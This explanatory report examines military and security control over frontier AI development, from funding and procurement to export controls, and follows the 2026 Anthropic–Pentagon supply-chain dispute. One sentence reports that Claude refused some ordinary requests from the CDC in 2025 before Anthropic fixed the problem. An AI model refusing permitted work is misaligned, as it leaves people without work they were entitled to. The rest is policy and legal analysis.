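# Military and Security Command over AI Development: Effects on Openness, Dissent and Internal Governance

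## What military or security command over AI development means

Security command over AI development means that armed forces, intelligence services or security officials decide what developers build, who works on it and who may know about it. In the United States, private companies still build the most capable general-purpose AI systems, known as frontier models, and largely decide what to train, whom to hire and how much to publish. As the models have gained military uses, some researchers and officials have argued that the state should take a much larger role, up to a single national project like the one that built the atomic bomb.

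Such proposals raise the question of whether military or security authority over AI development narrows debate, dissent and independent power. Openness is the extent to which people outside a project can see and discuss its results, methods, models and failures. Internal governance is the set of rules and bodies an organisation uses to decide on, review, record and, if necessary, halt its work. An independent centre of power is a body, such as a court, a legislature or a rival laboratory, that can refuse, investigate or contradict those in command without their permission. One of these can be damaged without the others. A secret programme may still have strict internal review, for example, and publishing everything does not ensure that anyone can stop a programme.

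### A ladder of control

Governments are already involved in AI development in many ways, most of which give them no command over it. A useful way to rank these is by how much the developer can still refuse.

In the weakest form of command, the government funds research that others carry out. From the 1960s the Pentagon's research agency, ARPA (today DARPA), financed much of the early academic work on AI at MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon. The researchers remained university employees and mostly published what they found. A funder influences research by choosing what to pay for, and that influence is significant when there is no other funder, but a laboratory that dislikes the terms can refuse the money.

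A military customer buys an AI product and negotiates the conditions of its use. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. AI companies have usage policies, which are rules on what customers may do with a model. The company and the military negotiate how far these rules bind the military, and either side can walk away, as happened in the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon in 2026.

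The relationship between the government and an AI company changes once the government can compel the company to act. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets a president make companies put government orders ahead of other customers' orders. In October 2023, President Biden issued an executive order that used the same law to require developers to report any training run above 10²⁶ computing operations and the results of their safety tests. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A company under legal compulsion still owns its laboratory and its model weights (the numbers learned in training, which let whoever holds them run the model), and it can go to court. Some writers call it soft nationalisation when laws, contracts and pressure accumulate until the government controls a private laboratory without owning it.

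In the strongest form of command, the government directs the work itself. In the Manhattan Project, the US Army Corps of Engineers ran the programme to build the atomic bomb. Its head from September 1942, General Leslie Groves, picked J. Robert Oppenheimer to direct the laboratory at Los Alamos and decided how much each group of scientists could know. Private contractors can still work inside a commanded project. The University of California operated Los Alamos under contract, and the chemical company DuPont built and ran the plutonium reactors at Hanford. Who can stop or redirect the work without anyone's permission is therefore a better test of command than who employs the staff. The AI equivalent would be a centralised project, a single national or allied effort that takes over the development of the most advanced systems.

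A government can have several levels of control over a company at once. The Pentagon buys from the same companies over which the president holds emergency powers, and those companies know this when they negotiate.

### Military, intelligence and civilian control

"Government control" covers three kinds of authority, each with its own laws and practices. Military control works through a chain of command, in which each person takes orders from and answers to the person above. For someone in uniform, disobeying a lawful order is a crime. A civilian scientist on a military project can't be charged with that crime, but the people who assign the scientist's work may be if they disobey their own orders.

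Intelligence control works more through secrecy than through orders. The CIA's staff are mostly civilians and can resign, but classification still binds them after they leave. Classification is a legal restriction that makes it an offence to disclose certain government information to unauthorised people. The National Security Agency (NSA), which collects foreign signals and protects government systems, is both an intelligence agency and part of the Department of Defense, and a serving general or admiral has customarily directed it.

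The NSA already has a role in AI policy. In the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order of June 2026, Trump refused to burden the industry with regulation but called for coordinated action on the security problems that advanced models create. The order set up a voluntary framework for developers. According to heise online's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else*, the NSA, the civilian cybersecurity agency CISA and the Treasury are to devise a secret benchmark that determines what counts as a frontier model. The NSA then applies the benchmark and informs developers "as appropriate". Because the benchmark is secret, outsiders cannot check the NSA's assessments.

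Civilian government control puts an ordinary department or commission in charge. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 moved the bomb programme from the Army to a civilian Atomic Energy Commission, and the information stayed secret, because the same Act created a legal category for atomic secrets. A change from military to civilian management therefore tells us little about openness. The current AI example is the Genesis Mission of November 2025, under which, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025), the Secretary of Energy is to join the national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data into one AI platform for research. In the text of the order, which Ballotpedia's *Executive Order* (2025) reproduces, Trump spoke of a race for global technology dominance, and he likened the effort to the Manhattan Project. But it is a civilian department's programme for using AI in science, and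 it leaves the frontier companies where they were. (The same department also looks after the country's nuclear warheads, so "civilian" is again a statement about management.)

The phrase "civilian control of the military" refers to the top of the chain of command, where an elected president and an appointed secretary give the generals their orders. A laboratory placed under those generals would still be under military command.

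### The garrison state, and why it did not arrive

The fear that security institutions might come to dominate the rest of society predates the atomic bomb. Its best-known statement is *The Garrison State*, a 1941 article by the American political scientist Harold Lasswell, published before the United States entered the Second World War. The article describes a society in which "specialists on violence" have become the most powerful group, displacing businessmen, whose speciality was bargaining.

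Lasswell's argument started from air power. Once bombers could reach any city, every civilian lived in danger, and it became reasonable to organise factories, schools and newspapers for war. People who understood war could then claim a say over anything that affected it, which was nearly everything. Soldiers would learn the skills of managers and propagandists, while elections and legislatures would lose their power or survive only as ceremony, all without a coup. Lasswell presented this as a possibility to guard against and said explicitly that it was not a firm prediction. Arguments for a national AI project often start from a similar premise, that the people responsible for security should control a technology that endangers everyone.

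In *The Soldier and the State* (1957), Samuel Huntington distinguished two ways for a democracy to keep a large permanent army without falling under its power. In subjective civilian control, civilians increase their own power over the armed forces, usually by drawing officers into civilian politics and values. Huntington objected that civilians are never one group, so some party, class or branch of government gains the most power and uses the army against the others. In objective civilian control, civilians set the goals and give officers wide autonomy in military matters, and in return the officers stay out of politics.

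Huntington preferred objective civilian control, which depends on a line between military matters and everything else. A warship is clearly military, but a frontier model can both look for holes in an enemy's network and draft a tax return, so officers with autonomy over "their" AI would hold authority over much that is not military. Morris Janowitz had already argued in *The Professional Soldier* (1960) that the line was disappearing as officers took on managerial and political tasks. Huntington's theory is also limited here because he wrote about civilians governing soldiers and had much less to say about civilians whom a government places under soldiers, such as scientists in a military project.

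The garrison state Lasswell described did not emerge in the United States, even though the early Cold War brought the permanent danger he expected to produce it. Officials proposed universal military training, higher taxes and central direction of industry, but Congress and business defeated or scaled back most of these plans. In *In the Shadow of the Garrison State* (2000), Aaron Friedberg credited a constitution that divides power between president and Congress, a public ideology suspicious of the state, and interest groups that opposed government involvement in their affairs. The government bought most of its weapons from private firms and let many of its own arsenals decline. Friedberg thought this helped the United States compete with the Soviet Union over the long term, because it left the American economy room to grow and innovate while the Soviet Union exhausted itself.

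Friedberg's account is the best historical reason to doubt that danger leads automatically to command, but it applies only partly to AI. He was mainly concerned with money, manpower and industry. Official secrecy grew greatly over the same years, and a contract can impose secrecy rules on a private firm without nationalising it. The restraint he described also came from particular groups that were strong enough to refuse. Evidence from the 1950s can't settle whether a handful of AI companies, several of which sell to the Pentagon, have that strength.

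### What the comparison is with

The realistic alternative to security command is development by a small number of companies that are themselves hierarchical and secretive, not by an idealised university. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, its technical report withheld the model's size, training data and computing power, citing both competition and safety. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported that OpenAI had pressed departing employees to promise never to criticise the company, and that those who refused could lose equity they had already earned. Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes at Meta, so the other shareholders cannot overrule him.

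Formal checks inside these companies can also fail. OpenAI's board had the legal power to dismiss its chief executive, Sam Altman, and used it in November 2023. Nearly the whole staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, and Altman was back within five days.

Employees in these episodes could still threaten to walk out together because another company would hire them to do the same work. Piper could publish the exit agreements without fear of an espionage charge, and OpenAI dropped the terms once the public knew about them. These actions depended on rival employers, a press free to print company documents, and the absence of a criminal penalty for discussing most company business, including complaints about management (though stealing trade secrets is a crime). They didn't depend on the companies being open or democratic. The useful comparison is how much of this would survive if the same laboratory,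 with the same ambitious executives, answered to security officials.

Voters also did not choose company executives and cannot remove them, a weakness that matters a great deal to the other side of the argument.

### Proposals for a national project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the fullest case for state control in his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024). Much of its chapter "The Project" is a forecast. He expected the US government to take charge by 2027 or 2028, through a joint venture or defence contracts that would tie AI laboratories and cloud companies to it roughly as Boeing and Lockheed Martin are tied to the Pentagon. He also expected the core researchers to move to a secure site.

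Aschenbrenner gave three reasons why this would be right. First, he wrote, a start-up cannot keep its model weights from a determined state's spies, whereas a government has the means and the legal powers to try. Second, he expected a short period of very fast progress in which developers would have to trade their lead for caution, and he thought that companies racing one another would not do it. Third, he thought command of a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, was too much power for a chief executive. A military chain of command at least ends with an elected president and is subject to courts, Congress and long-standing norms. This last reason depends on whether judges and legislators can still see the work and act on it once it is secret. If they can't, the project loses the checks that were supposed to make its chain of command safe.

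The idea gained official backing in November 2024 from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress. Its first recommendation was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to artificial general intelligence, which it defined as systems at least as good as humans across all cognitive domains. The commissioners asked for multiyear contracting authority and money for leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and for the Pentagon's highest priority rating on the supplies those companies need. These are the tools of a large customer with legal powers. They amount to less control than the program's name suggests, since General Leslie Groves had such tools and also ran the original Manhattan Project.

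Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang objected in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that China would notice such an effort and might sabotage it, so a bid for security would produce a more dangerous standoff. A centralised project need not be military or national. Ian Hogarth, a British investor who soon afterwards chaired his government's AI taskforce, proposed in the *Financial Times* in April 2023 that governments confine work on the most powerful systems to one highly secure facility, which he called "the Island". He wanted to slow the race, while the commissioners wanted to win it. Both plans would leave AI researchers very few places to do this work lawfully.

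### Where the United States stands

As of early December 2026, Washington has adopted none of these plans. Its dealings with the companies have been informal and sometimes private. After the White House met with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others in August, Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that the government was not publishing its rules for frontier models, and that smaller laboratories were unhappy about this.

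The main public document is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026. Trump signed it, and six executives signed for their companies: Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Sundar Pichai for Google, Jensen Huang for Nvidia, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta and Elon Musk for xAI. According to the text in Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary*, each company promised four layers of checks:

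- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether it behaves as its developers intend) during training and deployment, with attention to cyber, biological and chemical threats and to models that break into systems;
- an internal team that makes sure the controls work;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the board, which receives the reports and sees that the company fixes what they uncover.

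Trump called the accord morally binding, but it has no legal force. The signatories wrote that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the document establishes no government-appointed auditor and no single method of testing, which leaves each company to find its own examiner. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. The accord sits very low on the ladder of control because it gives no general, intelligence officer or elected official the power to halt a training run. It strengthens internal governance if the companies keep their word, but it leaves the balance of power between them and the state about where it was.

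Five days later, on 4 October, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force. (The name follows from an order of 29 September in which, as Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* records, he told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" wherever they would have written "Artificial Intelligence".) Its head is Jay Clayton, Director of National Intelligence since August, whose office oversees the US intelligence agencies. An Associated Press report, Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), lists three other leaders:

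- Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission;
- Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer;
- Scott Kupor, director of the Office of Personnel Management, which handles the civil service.

The Force reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar* lists Vice President JD Vance, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and Wiles among its members, with investor David Sacks and former Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice as outside participants.

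The White House has released little about the Force's powers, and most of what the public knows about its charter comes from the *Wall Street Journal*. Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI* reports, citing the *Journal*, that the Force has 120 days to assess AI's risks and opportunities and recommend what the federal government should do. It is also to review how the government learns of breaches and hacks, and to propose better responses "under existing authorities". Officials told the *Journal* that industry would remain the primary manager of risk. The Force therefore coordinates policy, and has no reported power to order a laboratory to train, stop or hand over a model.

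The charter does leave room for a larger government role. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that the Force will consider whether the law should require AI laboratories to tell the government about security breaches and attempts to bypass their safeguards. The administration may also extend the Force beyond 120 days or transfer its functions to a government agency.

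The significance of Clayton's appointment is debatable. An intelligence chief now leads the Force, with a Pentagon official among his deputies, and a coordinating body influences which risks reach the president first and who else hears about them. The *Washington Post*, as cited in Outlook India's *Trump Names Jay Clayton To Lead New 'Super Intelligence Force' On AI*, found that intelligence agencies had been seeking a bigger role in evaluating advanced models. But two of the three deputies come from civilian agencies, and Clayton has pointed to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which he once chaired, and the Federal Reserve as models for managing AI risk. Critics in Congress have mostly worried that the Force is too weak. Representative Lori Trahan complained that it lacked a durable, congressionally authorised strategy, and Representative Josh Gottheimer wondered whether it was a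 public-relations exercise.

The Justice Department has since set up its own task force, announced on 5 November. According to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*, it coordinates criminal and civil enforcement involving AI, includes the FBI and the department's National Security Division, and is the department's main contact with Clayton's group. Here the government does have legal powers, but they are a prosecutor's powers over unlawful conduct and do not let it choose what a laboratory builds.

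On 3 December members of the Force met the accord's corporate signatories, and the White House published a timetable afterwards. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire external auditors by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. They also "will aim" to have their board committees meet by 31 January. If the Force's 120 days began with Trump's announcement, its own report is due on 1 February 2027.

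## How a government gains control over a private laboratory

The US government's real influence over private AI laboratories comes from its older powers over money, purchasing, exports and wartime supply. None of the bodies it set up in the autumn of 2026 can order a laboratory to do anything. If officials use several of the older powers on one company, they can come close to soft nationalisation without anyone having decided on it. For each power, a company needs to know what the government must show before using it, what the company can still refuse, and who can overturn the decision.

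### Research funding

A government needs almost no justification to direct research it pays for. Congress votes the money and an agency chooses the projects. Under J. C. R. Licklider, the psychologist who ran it from 1962, ARPA's computing office started MIT's Project MAC in 1963 with about $2 million and largely let the researchers pick their own problems. The terms tightened when politics changed. The Mansfield Amendment of 1969 barred the Pentagon from funding research without a direct and apparent relationship to a military function, and ARPA began to ask for defined missions. In the mid-1970s, ARPA declined to renew a speech-understanding programme that had supported Carnegie Mellon and several other groups.

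Historians disagree about how deep this influence went. Paul Forman argued in *Behind Quantum Electronics* (1987) that military money had turned American physicists towards techniques the armed forces wanted, while the physicists still believed they set their own course. Daniel Kevles replied in 1990 that physics had no "true" course for the money to divert it from. Even on Forman's account, the money influenced which problems physicists chose to work on. It left most academic researchers free to publish and to leave.

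Universities could also refuse military work. After student protests, Stanford separated from the Stanford Research Institute in 1970, and MIT from its missile-guidance laboratory in 1973. Both laboratories continued military work independently, so the separations did more to protect the universities than to limit the Pentagon. An applicant who is denied a grant has few grounds to sue, although in a 2013 case about AIDS charities the Supreme Court held that the government cannot require recipients to profess its views as a condition of a grant.

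Today's frontier companies depend much less on such money. Anthropic's July 2025 Pentagon contract was worth much less than the billions the company later said it could lose if it were excluded.

### Contract terms and "all lawful uses"

A government customer can prefer one supplier's terms to another's without making a special finding. In *Perkins v. Lukens Steel* (1940), the Supreme Court confirmed that the government may decide with whom it deals and on what conditions. A supplier that dislikes the conditions can refuse to sell. Courts intervene mainly when officials use a contract to punish speech, because *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996) gave contractors some of the free-speech protection that public employees have.

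Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon (which the administration calls the Department of War) began as a negotiation of this kind. The fullest account is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024, and the Pentagon gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon was looser than its commercial one. It allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but it always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits were purely contractual. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude and could not enforce them technically.

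In the autumn of 2025, the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two prohibitions, which concerned surveillance and weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that a promise to obey the law was too weak because AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He objected to the weapons use because the company did not think Claude was reliable enough yet to do the job safely. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

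On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered an "any lawful use" clause into all his department's contracts for AI services. On 24 February he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, praised Claude's capabilities and called the company's concerns understandable. He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it still refused, he would either designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the rest of the government, or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without its limits on use. Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February.

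### Exclusion from procurement

A supply-chain risk designation is a US government finding that lets officials exclude a supplier from certain government contracts. It is stronger than ending a negotiation because it also affects companies that use the supplier's product in their own government work.

On 27 February, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help with the transition. Hegseth then announced that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could do any business with Anthropic. Agencies began to comply the same day. The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission rejected a request to use it, and the agency that looks after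 nuclear warheads issued stop-work orders. Over a hundred corporate customers told Anthropic they were worried about being associated with it, and one partner switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

The formal justification came afterwards. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official negotiating with Amodei, wrote a four-page memorandum dated 2 March, and Hegseth signed the determination on 3 March. Anthropic received notices under two statutes on 4 March. That morning, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a contract.

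Anthropic filed challenges in two courts on 9 March because challenges under one of the statutes go directly to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. In California, Judge Rita Lin issued a preliminary injunction on 26 March that restored the situation that existed before the February announcements but left the Pentagon free to replace Claude by ordinary lawful means. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation challenged there. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of courts managing how the Pentagon obtains AI during an armed conflict.

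The final rulings came on 27 August, when Lin decided for Anthropic on nearly all its claims, and on 25 September, when the D.C. Circuit decided 2–1 for the Pentagon.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 (Judge Lin) | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 (D.C. Circuit majority) |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the risk | an "adversary" | "any person" |
| Conduct covered | covert sabotage or subversion | deliberate control over how the product functions |
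| Bad motive | required | not required |
| Milder alternatives | Hegseth asserted that none existed, without examining any | the Pentagon had shown that none was available |
| Lack of advance notice | a breach of due process | a harmless error |
| Reason for the designation | public criticism of the government | refusal of a contract term |
| Result | struck down | upheld |

### Why the two statutes gave different results

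Congress passed § 3252 in 2010 because it feared that foreign suppliers would slip counterfeit parts or malicious code into military systems. Lin interpreted the law with that purpose in mind. Anthropic had openly stated its conditions and argued for them, which is close to the opposite of sabotage.

The law before the D.C. Circuit, § 4713, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, covers the risk that someone may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. According to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the majority took "manipulate" to mean "arrange, operate, or control". Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for himself and Judge Neomi Rao, reasoned that Anthropic manipulates how Claude works by training it to refuse certain tasks. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) reports that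 he called further manipulation a certainty and did not doubt the company's "noble intentions". In his view, motive was irrelevant under this statute, so his ruling was compatible with Lin's.

Katsas's reading fits the words of the statute, but its limits are hard to identify. Training consists largely of arranging how a model responds, so every AI developer does it. A legal analysis on Mondaq concludes that ordinary training, safety guardrails and contractual limits can all count as manipulation if they risk denying the government a function. The National Law Review likewise describes a law once associated with hostile suppliers becoming usable against domestic suppliers whose restrictions interfere with operations. The main remaining limit is the Secretary's own judgement that a restriction endangers national security, to which the majority gave considerable deference.

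The courts could rule differently without disagreeing about the technology. In his memorandum, Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude in the middle of an operation, but the government later dropped the claim because nobody disputed Anthropic's evidence that it cannot access a deployed model. The government argued instead that Anthropic might secretly alter a future version before delivering it. Lin answered that the Pentagon tests each new version and decides whether to install it. According to Mondaq's description of the ruling, the D.C. majority thought Claude's training alone could constrain operations, even if Anthropic had no access afterwards.

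The two courts also differed on procedure, and the statutes explain less of this difference. Lin held that Anthropic, as an American company, should have had notice and a chance to reply before the government labeled it a security risk, since there was no emergency. An early reply could have corrected the mistake about remote access. The D.C. majority accepted that the Pentagon had skipped the notice its own statute requires, but held that hearing from Anthropic would not have changed Hegseth's mind. This reasoning gives an odd advantage to officials who have firmly decided beforehand, because it is easier to call the missing hearing harmless in their cases.

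### Whether the designation punished speech

Lin relied heavily on timing in finding that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public statements. The two prohibitions had stood for about two years while officials praised Claude and cleared the company for secret work. Nobody mentioned a supply-chain risk until the dispute reached the newspapers, and the sanctions came one day after Amodei's statement. Hegseth accused the company of arrogance and "corporate virtue-signaling". Michael wrote in his memorandum that the risk had grown partly because of Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

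The government replied that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused in silence. It also pointed out that it had kept negotiating after the public statements, which officials seeking revenge would be unlikely to do. Lin drew the opposite conclusion, that the officials were prepared to make a deal once they had made a public example of the company. Because the February measures reached far beyond the government's own purchases, she judged them to be an exercise of state power rather than the choice of a dissatisfied customer.

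The D.C. majority found no connection between the designation and Anthropic's advocacy, and attributed the designation to the company's refusal of a contract term. The same three judges had already given that reason in an April order, reprinted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). The courts disagreed partly because they were reviewing different government actions. Lin judged the two social-media announcements together with the § 3252 designation, whereas the petition in Washington concerned the § 4713 notice, as the cover of Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) states. Removing one product from Pentagon contracts looks more like a customer's decision than banning all dealings with the company does.

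Still, both designations grew out of the same events, and the officials' own words support Lin on motive. The majority has a point about the trigger, because Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years without sanction and got into trouble when it turned down the clause. Most plausibly, the refusal started the conflict and the publicity made the punishment harsher. This makes the legal question harder, because a company that refuses a term on principle will usually want to say why.

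### The Pentagon's case against a supplier's veto

The best evidence for the Pentagon's position is Michael's sworn statement about a meeting on 4 December 2025. According to the statement, Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its prohibitions. Lin treated this as an offer to relax the usage policy and found no other sign that Anthropic wanted a part in operational decisions. An officer would understandably hear it differently, because a commander could be left waiting for a private company's answer in the middle of an operation.

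Two incidents added to the distrust. In 2025 Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the commercial version, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. Later an Anthropic executive asked a software vendor about Claude's role in a military operation. Press reports in the court record, cited by RedState, identify the operation as the capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in January 2026. Michael took the question as a challenge to the operation, but Amodei assured the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection, and nobody has shown that the company tried to interfere.

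Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration, argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but that a supplier of something critical to a mission should not keep control over lawful military uses. Katsas and Rao raised a related worry at the hearing in May. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* quotes Katsas as saying that the model might not work as the government wants, and Rao as calling it "a fundamental black box". Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who later dissented, saw no evidence of malice and called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach by the government".

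A democratic argument also supports the Pentagon. Voters choose the president and Congress, who decide what the armed forces may lawfully do, and nobody elected Amodei. That is a good reason for the Pentagon to buy another model. Lin agreed it was free to do so, and Anthropic had offered to make the switch easier. The argument is a much weaker reason to forbid a defence contractor to use Claude for unrelated commercial work, and the government's lawyers conceded that Hegseth had no legal authority for that part of his order.

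### The request for a rehearing

Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, before either the same panel or all its active judges. The company argued in its petition, quoted in CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*, that the panel had turned a law about hostile foreigners into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor". A week later, 17 former security officials supported the request, including Avril Haines, a former Director of National Intelligence. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports their argument that no developer can promise safe products if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes may get it designated a security risk.

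The administration opposed the petition on 18 November, telling the court that the case raises no legal question of wide importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small sample, and the petition was still pending in late November.

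Lin's injunction still blocks the broader measures, but the Pentagon can enforce the § 4713 order. According to Mondaq, a contractor has to remove Claude only when a Pentagon contracting officer directs it to in writing, and only from work on the contract concerned. The company may keep using Claude elsewhere, though it should be able to document the separation.

### How other laboratories and their staff responded

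Refusing did Anthropic more harm because the Pentagon had other vendors. At the February meeting, Hegseth told Amodei that the department's other vendors had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over it. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break. In an internal memo that leaked in early March, Amodei called the "safety layer" in OpenAI's deal "safety theater" and accused both parties of lying about the issues. The memo is weak evidence of what OpenAI's contract allows, because it is the opinion of a rival writing in anger.

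The industry seemed willing to compete for the contract, but it did not seem to want the government to have the power to impose such sanctions. Staff of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in Washington in their personal capacities. In California, 38 people working on AI told Lin that the sanctions would discourage professional debate about the technology's risks. Four technology trade associations, including TechNet and the Information Technology Industry Council, also supported Anthropic, as did former service secretaries and retired senior officers.

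### Early access to models

Early access lets officials learn about a model before the public or foreign rivals have it. The framework in the June 2026 executive order is voluntary and binds only the agencies, so a company can legally decline to take part. A developer that thinks the NSA has misclassified its model would struggle to challenge the decision, because the benchmark is secret and a court has little to review when the government has only invited the company to participate.

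Anthropic had been giving such access before the order. In April 2026 it announced Project Glasswing, which would use its new Mythos model to find and repair software weaknesses. The company briefed senior officials before any release, later gave government partners access, and committed substantial resources at no cost to national security customers. Amodei had friendly talks at the White House on 17 April, and journalists reported at about that time that the NSA and NASA were starting to use Mythos. All this happened within weeks of the Pentagon's finding that Anthropic was an unacceptable security threat, and Lin cited it as evidence that the finding was not sincere.

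A company that voluntarily gives the government early access to its models may still be under pressure to do so. A company in court with one part of the government, for example, has good reasons to cooperate with the others. Officials cannot use early access to delay or alter a model, but they can use it to identify models they might want to restrict by other means.

### Export controls

Export controls are a stronger lever because breaking them is a crime. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 the Commerce Department can require a licence before a company sends a listed technology abroad, on grounds of national security or foreign policy. It can also write to a single company and impose a licence requirement on a particular product. The rules treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country, which gives officials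 a say over who may work on it. (The section on security vetting deals with the effects on research.)

In January 2025 the Biden administration extended these controls to the weights of the most advanced closed models, and the Trump administration abandoned the rule four months later. In June 2026 the government issued an export-control directive on two models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The directive applied even to the company's own foreign staff, though access to the models was later restored. It was a much stronger form of control than ending a contract, because a nationality restriction can take people off a project, while losing a customer leaves the laboratory's work unchanged. Lin's preliminary injunction was in force at the time, but it covered only the measures of February and March.

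Companies have few ways to challenge an export-control decision. The 2018 Act exempts these decisions from the ordinary law under which courts review agencies, the law Anthropic used to win part of its case in California. Companies can still bring constitutional claims, which have occasionally worked. In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged export rules that stopped him from publishing encryption software. A federal appeals panel held in 1999 that the rules were an unconstitutional restraint on speech. The full court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, but the government relaxed the rules before the court could decide. A company that keeps its weights secret would find it harder than Bernstein, who wanted to publish his code, to argue that they are speech.

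### Compulsion under the Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act can force a company to fill an order, whereas the powers described so far stop it from selling or sharing something. Before giving an order priority, the president must judge that doing so is necessary or appropriate to promote the national defence, which is an easy test to meet. Wilful refusal can be punished by a fine or up to a year in prison.

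The Act plainly lets the Pentagon claim priority for a product that a company already sells. Hegseth's threat in February went further, because he wanted Claude on terms that Anthropic had never offered. The regulations under the Act allow a supplier to reject an order if the buyer will not meet the supplier's regularly established terms of sale. Anthropic could have argued that its two prohibitions were such terms, and the government could have answered that a supplier should not be able to use its own terms to avoid the Act. A demand to retrain Claude so that it stopped refusing certain tasks would have required even more, because Anthropic would have had to make a new product. No court has settled these questions, because Hegseth chose to exclude Anthropic instead. Lin noted that Hegseth's two threats contradicted each other, since one treated Anthropic as essential to national security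 and the other treated it as a danger to national security.

Courts can restrain even a wartime president who acts without authority from Congress. In 1952 the Supreme Court ordered President Truman to return the steel mills he had seized to prevent a strike during the Korean War. The precedent protects companies less when Congress has already granted the power, as it has in the Defense Production Act. It also didn't help Anthropic against Trump's instruction to the agencies, because Judge Lin rejected the company's claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers. She ruled for the company on other grounds.

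### Pressure on speech and internal rules

The disputes of 2026 are good evidence that the government can make a company's internal rules more expensive to keep. Two prohibitions in Anthropic's usage policy, which is part of its internal governance, led to threats against business worth many times its Pentagon contract. After the September ruling, other suppliers have to consider that a safeguard could lose them their defence work. Outsiders would notice if a company responded by dropping a safeguard, but not if it never wrote one.

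The evidence about speech is less clear. The government's lawyers pointed out that Anthropic "continues to speak freely" and that its valuation had risen, though Lin attributed this to her injunction. The trade associations told her that their members feared similar treatment, but that does not show that anyone kept quiet. The effect is probably greatest on smaller suppliers, who could not afford two lawsuits and have no model that the NSA wants.

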